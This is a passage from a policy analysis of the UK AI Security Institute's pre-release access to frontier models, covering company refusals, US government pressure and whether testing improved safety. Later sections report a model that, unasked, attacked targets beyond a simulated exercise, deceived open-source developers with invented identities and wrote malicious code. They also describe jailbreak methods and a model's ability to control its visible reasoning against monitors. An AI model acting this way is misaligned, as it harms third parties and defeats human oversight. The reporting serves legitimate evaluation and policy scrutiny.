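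Then, in September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI while the White House was asking for American tests to come first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would also go without Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed this. On 12 October the UK government said pre-release testing would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to reviews by the American government.

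At the start of December, AISI published the results of testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network, and it plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the models' safeguards were disabled. Ordinary customers cannot disable them, so OpenAI almost certainly helped. Neither article gives the date AISI first received the models, but The Next Web reported in September that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra.

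The table gives the main public evidence up to early December 2026. "Confirmed" means that AISI, a minister or the developer has acknowledged it. "Reported" means that it rests on press reports alone.

| Developer | Model and date | Access for AISI | Source and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Ultra, early 2024 | Before release | The Verge Today, from the Financial Times; reported |
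| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Only after release | Google, to TIME; confirmed |
| Google | Gemini 3, late 2025 | Before release | Premise of a question on Parallel Parliament; likely, but the minister did not confirm it |
| Anthropic | Models up to April 2024 | None before release | Politico, cited by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee; reported |
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | Before release | AISI's joint evaluation with its American counterpart; confirmed |
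| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week before release | Charnock and colleagues; likely |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, though Anthropic did not release it to the public | AISI and The New York Times; confirmed |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Before release | Minister, on Westminster Brief; confirmed |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Withheld | AISI's director, cited by Stan; confirmed |
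| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Withheld at launch | Kelly; reported |
| OpenAI | Models up to April 2024 | None before release | Politico, cited by the same committee; reported |
| OpenAI | o1, late 2024 | Before release | AISI's joint evaluation with its American counterpart; confirmed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, summer 2025 | Prototype safeguards and versions without refusals, from May | OpenAI; confirmed |
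| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Pre-release version | The Next Web; reported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Withheld at launch | Kelly; reported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026 | Tested without safeguards; timing unclear | Help Net Security; test confirmed |
| Meta | Models up to April 2024 | None before release; later access unknown | Politico, cited by the same committee; reported |
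| Microsoft | Took part in the Bletchley arrangement | Unknown | Pinsent Masons, for the arrangement only |
| xAI | All models | Unknown | A minister declined to answer, on Parallel Parliament |
| DeepSeek and the maker of GLM | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | Tested as open-weight models, so no permission needed | AI Security Institute; confirmed |

"Unknown" does not mean that the company refused. Meta may have let AISI test models after 2024 without either side announcing it, and AISI can test any model whose weights Meta publishes. The Chinese developers on the list also publish their weights, but relying on published weights means AISI can start testing only when everyone else can.

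Access to closed models partly makes up for this late start. AISI found that the two Chinese models performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If Anthropic or OpenAI lets AISI test a new ability early, the government gets some months of warning before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

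### Why nobody outside can calculate a rate

In an October 2025 answer, available on Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. He said it tested both before and after deployment, but did not say how many models it had tested at each stage or how many releases it had not tested. In January 2026 a parliamentarian, assuming that Google had given early access to Gemini 3, asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on tests or access, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

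To work out how often companies refuse, an outsider would need to know how many unreleased models AISI asked for and how many it received. Counting untested releases would give the wrong answer, because AISI doesn't ask for every model. In 2024 it chose models by estimating their risk, using evidence such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

The known cases are not a random sample either. Companies like to announce their cooperation, while refusals mostly become public when someone talks to a journalist. The table leaves out confidential tests, so AISI's coverage could be better than it shows, but some refusals may also have gone unreported.

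Even with a complete list, people could disagree about how to count. In an invented example, a developer releases ten models in two years, and its best score on an ability scale rises from 100 to 200. Three major releases add 85 of those points (30, 30 and 25), and seven minor updates add the other 15.

| Models AISI tests before release | Share of releases | Share of the gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
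| All three major releases | 30% | 85% |
| All seven minor updates | 70% | 15% |
| Two major releases, missing one worth 30 points | 20% | 55% |

In the first row, a minister could claim 85% coverage and a critic could say that AISI had missed 70% of releases, and both would be right. The minister's measure is better for early warning, because new dangers mostly come with new abilities. But a minor update can weaken a model's safeguards without adding any ability, and a cheap minor model may have the most users. A single refusal can matter a lot, as the last row shows, because missing one major release lowers coverage by 30 points, twice as much as missing every minor update.

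### What a developer gains and loses

The most obvious benefit to companies is free expert testing. AISI's red team recently took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips, and Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". But developers can get good testers elsewhere. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data when an evaluation needs them, which is more than OpenAI reported giving AISI in 2025.

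AISI's classified knowledge is much harder to replace. Without it, a private firm may be unable to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work. But American companies can ask their own government, so this advantage is not unique to Britain.

Cooperation can also help a company's reputation. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The findings supported Anthropic's decision to restrict access and were good advertising for the model's abilities. A company that helps AISI may also earn goodwill with ministers who could later regulate it.

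One reason to refuse access is that testing can delay a launch. If AISI tests the model while the company finishes its own checks, there may be no delay, but a serious finding on the last day could still postpone the launch by weeks. A delay puts the company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals don't take part. Every extra tester is also another possible source of leaks, and a company that cooperates with one government may have to repeat the work for others, as Clegg complained.

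An unwelcome finding can harm a company even though AISI cannot block a release. In the June debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable 5 before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". Nobody could have made that criticism if Anthropic had refused AISI access. A company that refuses testing can also more easily claim that it did not know about a flaw.

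### When cooperation should fail

A developer that cares only about its own interests should give access when

$$F + R + G > dV + L + pU.$$

Here $F$ is the value to the company of fixing flaws with AISI's help, $R$ is the gain in reputation and $G$ is the goodwill. On the other side, $d$ is the number of days of delay, $V$ is the cost of each day, and $L$ is the expected cost of leaks. The last term is the chance $p$ of an unwelcome finding times its cost $U$.

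The developer can also choose when to give AISI access and for how long. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a five-day test before launch is worth £12m to the company, a two-day test before launch £8m, and a test after launch £4m. Each day of testing before launch delays the launch by a day. The expected cost of leaks is £1m, and a 10% chance of a finding that costs £20m adds another £2m. For simplicity, both expected costs are the same for all three tests. The table shows the company's net gain.

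| Situation | Five days before launch | Two days before launch | After launch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival: a day costs £1m | £4m | £3m | £1m | Five-day test |
| A rival is near: a day costs £1.5m | £1.5m | £2m | £1m | Two-day test |
| A rival is about to launch: a day costs £3m | −£6m | −£1m | £1m | Test after launch |
| No close rival, but a 50% chance of a bad finding | −£4m | −£5m | −£7m | Refuse |

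A developer in a race will therefore probably shorten or postpone the test before it refuses outright. The Gemini 2.5 Pro case fits this. Google wrote at the time that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap", and AISI received the model after the launch. The short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be another example, though Anthropic's reasons are not public.

The refusals Politico reported in 2024 also fit this account. AISI was a few months old and had little record of finding flaws that companies would want to know about, so $F$ and $R$ were small, and companies did not know how long its tests would take. By the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI were both providing models before release, although no law had changed.

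Anthropic had little reason to refuse AISI access to Mythos Preview. It was not planning a public launch, so a delay mattered little, and it was already saying publicly that the model was dangerous, so it would hardly have minded AISI reaching the same conclusion. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are better evidence for the voluntary system, because Anthropic let AISI look for flaws in those models before releasing them.

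The refusals of September 2026 had a different cause. When the White House asks an American company to wait, ignoring the request could harm the company far more than anything AISI can offer would help it. A general dislike of outside testers does not explain the refusals well. At about the time Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to AISI, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

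The prediction in the table's last row is the most worrying. There is no confirmed example of it, but that is only mildly reassuring. A company that hid a model because it expected a bad result would have no reason to admit it, and the government would not comment.

All of these explanations were given after the event, and a formula with this many terms can fit almost any decision. A stricter test would compare how many days AISI got with each model against how soon a rival launched. If competition is the main problem, the shortest tests should fall just before rival launches. AISI has the dates to check this and could publish the result without naming a company.

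### Whether the prospect of a law keeps companies cooperating

The threat of legislation that Camrose made to companies in 2023 faded slowly. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle said that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the press was reporting that the government had delayed its plans in order to fit better with the Trump administration's approach, according to TIME. The government still welcomed the findings on the need to legislate in its response to the Commons committee, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. A year later Narayan called the question of legislation "secondary".

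AISI received Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the spring and early summer of 2026, even as a British law became less likely. Access should have become worse if fear of that law had been the main reason for cooperating, so this is fairly good evidence that other motives were enough for Anthropic at the time. It doesn't show that the threat had no effect, because AISI was also getting better at testing, which would have made cooperation more attractive, and the European Union's enforcement powers were about to begin.

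A general promise to legislate is also a weak incentive to give access. If the bill is coming anyway, a company faces the same law whether or not it lets AISI test its models. Even if one refusal would trigger a law, all developers would share the burden, while only the company that refused would benefit from launching early. A company that wants national rules, as OpenAI said it did in September 2026, may not see the law as a punishment.

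Political pressure from a company's home country can persuade it to give access. OpenAI made its November agreements with private evaluators after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and said the agreements supported its commitments under a White House accord. California sued the company around the same time. No statute gave those evaluators a right to access, but American politicians have far more influence over OpenAI than British ministers do.

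The threat could even backfire if companies expect AISI itself to receive the new powers. In the formula, that would raise $U$, because what a company shows AISI now could later be used against it. Ministers could reduce this risk by promising the powers to a separate regulator. They could also discourage refusal by announcing that they would introduce a bill if a company withheld a major model.

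## How far access depends on the United States government

British ministers can reward developers for cooperating or threaten them with legislation, but almost all the developers AISI depends on are American-owned and also need good relations with the US government. That government can therefore prevent a developer from accepting AISI's help even when the developer wants it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its two most advanced models. In September, according to press reports, it privately asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI.

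### The June export controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

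Lutnick cited national security, and he and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. He used export controls, which governments normally apply to goods such as advanced computer chips. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, reports that lawyers considered this the first use of export controls on a live AI service. According to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, the Commerce Department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 1 July.

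AISI had already tested both models before their release. The order's wording would have covered AISI's British staff from 12 June, but neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the institute's access stopped. On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models". Narayan neither confirmed nor disputed this, and talked instead about how Britain could become less dependent.

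An executive order published ten days before the June order provides for developers to show their most capable models to the American government before any other partner. RUSI points out that this preview is voluntary, but that the threshold for which models it covers is classified. AISI therefore may not know in advance which models it will have to wait for.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time an Anthropic model had been released without AISI's pre-release tests. If Politico's 2024 reports were right, it was only the first known case since Anthropic began cooperating later that year.

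The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter, published in September, in which AISI confirmed the refusal. AISI conceded that, by Anthropic's account at the time of the release, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". It also claimed that it was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic and had "long-standing arrangements" for testing the major developers' models. Those arrangements were in place when Anthropic withheld the model, so they did not guarantee access. In the quoted passage, AISI did not explain the refusal or say whether it expected to get the model later.

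MPs had little chance to question AISI. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his committee had waited almost two months to be offered a meeting, and that the date offered fell during a parliamentary recess. Two days later the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about the refusal. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

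Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Some British officials suspected that the American administration had asked it to, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Only vetted American organisations received the model, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. ITPro also reports that Anthropic had offered that government more early access to end the June dispute.

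But AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra in the same week, so either the US government had made no general request by then or OpenAI did not follow it. The evidence would fit a request made only to Anthropic. It would also fit Anthropic deciding on its own to avoid another dispute with the US government.

### The request and its reversal

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Its sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan quotes the American explanation: "Because they're American companies". OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. The British government said publicly that AISI was still working closely with the American government and both companies.

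Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) says that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 after a request from the White House, but it dates that request to late September, weeks after the model's release. The request can therefore explain why AISI reportedly did not get access to Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, but not why it did not get access to Mythos 5.1, unless the White House had made an earlier, unreported request.

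LBC later called the request a "ban", and Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" testers outside the United States. The September reports describe only a request, with no legal order behind it. A company can refuse a request, although it might not feel free to after the events of June.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives or either company, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said ministers had spent weeks working with the American government and the developers, at the United Nations and at a gathering the King held in Scotland, to keep AISI's access.

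Narayan's announcement proved less than it seemed to, because it concerned Gemini, which is Google's model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He was also "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that was a forecast. The Indian Express added that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

Better evidence came in December, when OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, released two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI was therefore very probably giving early access again by November. Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have announced by early December that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

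### A second permission

AISI now needs permission from both the developer and the American government to test an American model early. Better testing, discretion and a good relationship with the company's engineers may secure the developer's permission, but they do much less to secure the government's.

A refusal by the US government can also do more damage than a refusal by one company. If Anthropic withholds a model, AISI can still learn a good deal about the state of the art from OpenAI's and Google's models. Suppose each of the three companies withholds its newest model 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. AISI would then have access to none of them 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the US government blocks all three at once, the chance of having none rises to about 5%.

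Outsiders also find it harder to judge a company's motives. A developer that fears an embarrassing result can keep quiet and let people assume that the US government blocked access. A developer that wanted to cooperate has good reason not to complain publicly about its own government. So the Mythos 5.1 case is poor evidence of whether Anthropic wanted to cooperate.

Even a friendly American review leaves AISI less time to test if it has to come first. If each government needs three weeks and a developer has four weeks left before launch, AISI gets only one. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report from November, says that the American testing centre has no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Any delay or political interference there would also delay British tests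 that had to wait for the American review.

### What a British statute could have done

A British law works through a company's sales and property in Britain, so it cannot cancel an order from the US government. The table shows what a legal duty to give AISI access might achieve in four situations.

| What Washington does | Is the model on sale in Britain? | What the British duty could achieve |
|---|---|---|
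| Makes a request | Yes | The developer has a legal reason to decline the request |
| Makes a request | No | Very little, unless the duty also covers related models |
| Issues an order | Yes | Britain can keep the product off its market until AISI has tested it |
| Issues an order | No | Nothing |

The duty would have been most useful in late September. OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required them to show AISI any model they wanted to sell in Britain. The White House would have had to drop its request or issue a formal order, which needs a legal basis and can be challenged in court by a company. That would have made blocking AISI more awkward, though still possible. A peer quoted on Westminster Brief said that in June Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

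A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because no British organisation could get it. The European Commission had held enforcement powers over general-purpose models for a month by then, but if no organisation outside the United States had access, the Commission didn't either. Nobody has said whether it asked. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, as was reportedly the case with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Parliament could draft a broader law under which selling Fable 5.1 in Britain would trigger a duty to show AISI Mythos 5.1.

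A statute would have helped least in June, because Anthropic would have had to break one country's law to obey the other's. A developer might earn £40bn a year, £1.5bn of it in Britain. If Parliament set the fine for withholding a model at 10% of worldwide turnover, the fine would be £4bn. But the developer could avoid future fines by leaving Britain, so it would stand to lose at most about £1.5bn a year, however large the fine. If it defied the American government, it could lose most of its business and its executives could be prosecuted. It would obey the American order, and a British court might well accept that order as a reasonable excuse. The developer would then probably delay its British launch until the Americans lifted their order, which would be too late for AISI to give early warning.

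Britain has successfully defied American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid several companies from complying, and they shipped turbines built in Scotland. The United States dropped the controls that November. Those turbines were in Scotland, where a British minister's order had force, but the developers keep most of their unreleased models on servers under American control.

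### Guarantees between governments

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments and stop relying on commercial contracts. This is the most direct remedy for AISI, because the guarantee would come from the government that can refuse access. The two governments could agree that their testers start on the same day, so that neither has to wait for the other to finish. They could also limit the length of an American review and require notice before the United States suspends access. Their institutes tested models together in 2024, and Britain can offer a larger testing budget than the American centre has.

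Any such agreement would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which was also the basis for the June order. A broad exception would make the guarantee useless in the cases where AISI most needs it. A better agreement would exempt AISI's security-cleared testers from bans on foreign users, since letting 20 government scientists study a dangerous model is very different from selling it to the public.

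Trump may be more willing to make a narrow deal than a broad one. In September, after Burnham had called for a single set of global principles, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", but within three weeks his administration had reportedly given way on testing. Neither government appears to have published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Britain's access is guaranteed or could end with the next dispute.

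### Joint action by middle powers

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries would have more commercial leverage if they acted together. If ten countries the size of Britain made access a condition of sale, the developer in the example would risk £15bn a year by refusing access, rather than £1.5bn. That might be enough to make it resist a request from the US government, though probably not an order.

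Britain would also risk more than its partners by joining a bloc that confronted Washington, because AISI might lose the kind of special treatment it had with Mythos Preview. Kendall seems to have recognised the problem, since she said that working with other countries should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States. Sharing test methods and results is less risky than making joint demands, but it does not give anyone access to a withheld model.

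Researchers at the University of Oxford want middle powers to go further and build advanced AI together. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where Europe funded its own system, Galileo, because it feared that America might deny it access to GPS. Galileo took well over a decade to begin service. A similar AI project could give the US government a commercial reason to treat its allies better long before the project produced a competitive model, but only if American companies believed that the project's members would fund it.

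### British models and British computers

The government told the Lords in June that it was investing £1.6bn in Britain's own AI capabilities, with £500m directly for British AI firms and £1.1bn for a hardware plan. Narayan told MPs that this did not include spending "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model. He preferred to secure enough chips, buy them from more suppliers, and develop British strengths in selected areas, such as chip design and drug discovery, where other countries might eventually depend on Britain in turn.

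Oxford researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. By that estimate, foreign companies or their governments could cut off all but about a fortieth of the capacity in Britain.

A British AI model would give hospitals and the armed forces a system that the US government could not cut off, but AISI would still need access to American models because other people will use them, including people who want to attack Britain. AISI would learn almost nothing from a British model about whether the next version of Claude or GPT could break into a bank's computer systems.

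Woodward and Rogoyski think matching the American frontier is unrealistic. They would rather see frontier models run on computers in Britain, where a foreign government could not simply turn them off. This would also put the weights under British jurisdiction, as the turbines were in 1982. But a developer might refuse for fear of theft, and the US government could forbid the export. Local copies would also secure access only to the versions already in Britain, while AISI needs access to new versions to give early warnings.

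Open-weight models are a partial substitute for closed frontier models, since the Chinese ones are only months behind at hacking. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home, and if it asked allies to do the same, it would control both Britain's main supply of models and its substitute.

Google DeepMind's staff in London may already give Britain stronger leverage. If Washington applied an order like the one in June to Google, many of them would lose access to models they helped to build. Such an order would harm Google much more than cutting off a foreign testing body would, and so would perhaps be less attractive to Washington. This leverage does not protect AISI's access to models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

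Some protection does not depend on access to models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. They argue, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that a pound spent on fixing such weaknesses in critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than one spent on training an advanced model. Those fixes would also limit the damage from a model that AISI had been unable to test.

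## Whether the testing has made AI systems safer

When AISI does get access to a model, its testers nearly always find something wrong with it. A finding makes the model safer only if the developer acts on it and the repair lasts. Even then, AISI deserves credit only if the repair would not have happened without its testing.

There is plenty of public evidence that AISI finds faults, and some good evidence that developers fix them. There is little evidence that the fixes last, and almost no published evidence of what would have happened without AISI.

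### The repairs of 2025

The institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which both companies described that autumn, is the best evidence that AISI's findings change products. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and CAISI found that Anthropic's filters were vulnerable to, among other things, requests disguised in ciphers, malicious instructions planted in text for the model to read, and attacks that software refined automatically. Anthropic improved particular filters and changed the architecture of its safeguards. The new architecture may matter more than the individual fixes, because it can stop attacks that the testers never tried.

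OpenAI also made changes in response to AISI's reports. Both companies chose what to disclose, but they had little reason to invent faults in their own products. It is fairly safe to conclude that AISI found real weaknesses and that the companies did something about them.

It is harder to tell whether those changes lasted, because developers rebuild part of their protection for each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes filters that detect patterns inside the model as it writes. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains separate filters for each, and a repair to one model's filter may not carry over to the next model's.

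OpenAI retests new models with jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods, and it found no material regressions in GPT-6 Astra. It did not say how many of those jailbreaks came from AISI, but they probably include the ones AISI reported in 2025. OpenAI also thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it can claim at most that the old attacks still fail.

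The number of flaws a developer fixes is a poor measure of how much safer its product has become. Suppose a hypothetical filter has one flaw that takes an expert an hour on average to find, and nine that each take 100 hours on average. An expert looking for any flaw would find one in about 55 minutes on average. Fixing all nine hard flaws would raise that average only to an hour, while fixing the easy one would raise it to about 11 hours.

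### What the 40-fold figure measures

The time an expert takes to get past a model's safeguards is a more useful measure, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives it for two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in the older model, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the newer one. The jailbreaks succeeded 98% and 89% of the time, respectively.

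This comparison covers only two unnamed models in one of the best-defended fields, not the whole industry. AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, and that some very recent systems could be jailbroken with basic, publicly available methods. Developers of open-weight models have made less progress, because users can easily remove a model's trained refusals and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

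Two timings also say little about the size of the improvement. Suppose an expert who is searching for a jailbreak has the same chance of success in every minute. Search times then vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. If $\theta$ is the true ratio between the average times for the two models and $R$ is the ratio that AISI happened to measure, then

$$P\left(\frac{R}{\theta} > x\right) = \frac{1}{1+x}.$$

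The measured ratio will therefore fall between 1/39 and 39 times the true one in 95% of cases. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the true ratio could be from about 1.1 to about 1,600. The later model was very probably harder to break, but the "40 times" figure is only a rough estimate. AISI may also have picked this pair because the contrast was so clear.

The two experts also had somewhat different tasks. The one who took 10 minutes used a publicly known weakness, while the one who took seven hours had to invent a new attack. If someone published the new attack and the developer didn't fix the flaw, the next attacker might also need only minutes. It therefore matters how quickly a developer fixes flaws, as well as how hard its safeguards are to break.

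AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including one that took seven hours to break. AISI expected a novice to take far longer. But in February 2026 it announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may become a less useful measure of how well a system is defended.

AISI had not listed a second edition of the Trends Report on its blog by 25 November 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement continued. Its red team spent six hours on an OpenAI chatbot in the spring, but that figure cannot be added to the comparison because the test concerned hacking, which companies defend against differently from biological misuse.

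A model can also become both harder to jailbreak and more dangerous once jailbroken. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet. Jailbroken models gave answers about as accurate as those of similar models with no safeguards. So even a true 40-fold improvement in safeguards would not show that the public had become safer.

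### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated attacks

AISI's 2026 work on GPT-6 Astra, for example, produced a serious finding that had no known effect on a release. The work concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other programs rely on. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach any real system.

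Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, though nobody had asked it to. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust. AISI published its full findings on 28 September. The Next Web reported that Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

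The system card from 3 September gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI may have added scenarios or counted differently in the later work. The card also reports that when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the rate fell by a factor of 30, to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. At that rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks could still expect about 40 attacks.

Astra often considered whether the situation was simulated, and sometimes noticed real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI was running further experiments on this. There is still some reason to worry, because other companies' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions, and agents in one of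 AISI's own tests acted against real people and organisations.

OpenAI included AISI's first results in the card it published on launch day, so it knew about the attacks when it launched Astra. It does not appear to have credited any change in Astra to those results. It did add a system that watches for unauthorised actions when Astra uses tools and can pause some conversations. This might catch a supply-chain attack, but OpenAI said its internal use of Astra had shaped the safeguard. The card's change log, which runs to 29 September, does not mention AISI. On 29 September, the day after AISI published its findings, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

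AISI's result also complicates one of the card's main claims, that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI had tested whether the two models would cheat on very hard hacking problems by attacking systems outside the task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In a fairly similar test, AISI found that Astra behaved worse than Sol.

Both results could be right, because OpenAI planted two specific services near the task, while AISI let the model choose targets on a simulated internet. OpenAI warned that a score of zero on its test did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI found one that Astra crossed. This is good evidence that outside testers can find behaviour that a company's own tests miss, even when the company has looked for the same kind of behaviour. But the card's summary of AISI's test gave no figure for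 Sol, so readers did not learn until 25 days after the launch that the newer model had done worse.

AISI also examined whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could do so only for problems that take a person under 4 minutes. Astra followed instructions about what to put in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with these abilities could more easily hide what it was doing, though AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

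AISI confirmed a weakness that OpenAI's own researchers had already found. In their test of reasoning of a similar length, Astra controlled what it wrote 61% of the time and Sol 16%. OpenAI released Astra because it thought the model's better behaviour outweighed the loss of monitoring. It promised not to accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that its models are well behaved.

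The table sets out how far the evidence goes in each of the main public cases.

| Case | Did AISI find a problem? | Did the developer change something? | Did the change last? | Would it have happened without AISI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Yes, with CAISI | Yes | Unknown | Perhaps in part, since CAISI was testing too |
| Biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Some indirect evidence | Unknown |
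| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 2026 | Yes | No known change; Anthropic had already restricted access | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Safeguards on Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, according to a peer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, September 2026 | Yes | No known change | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra's control over its written reasoning, September 2026 | Yes | No known change | Not applicable | OpenAI found the problem too |

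### Whether AISI has ever delayed a release

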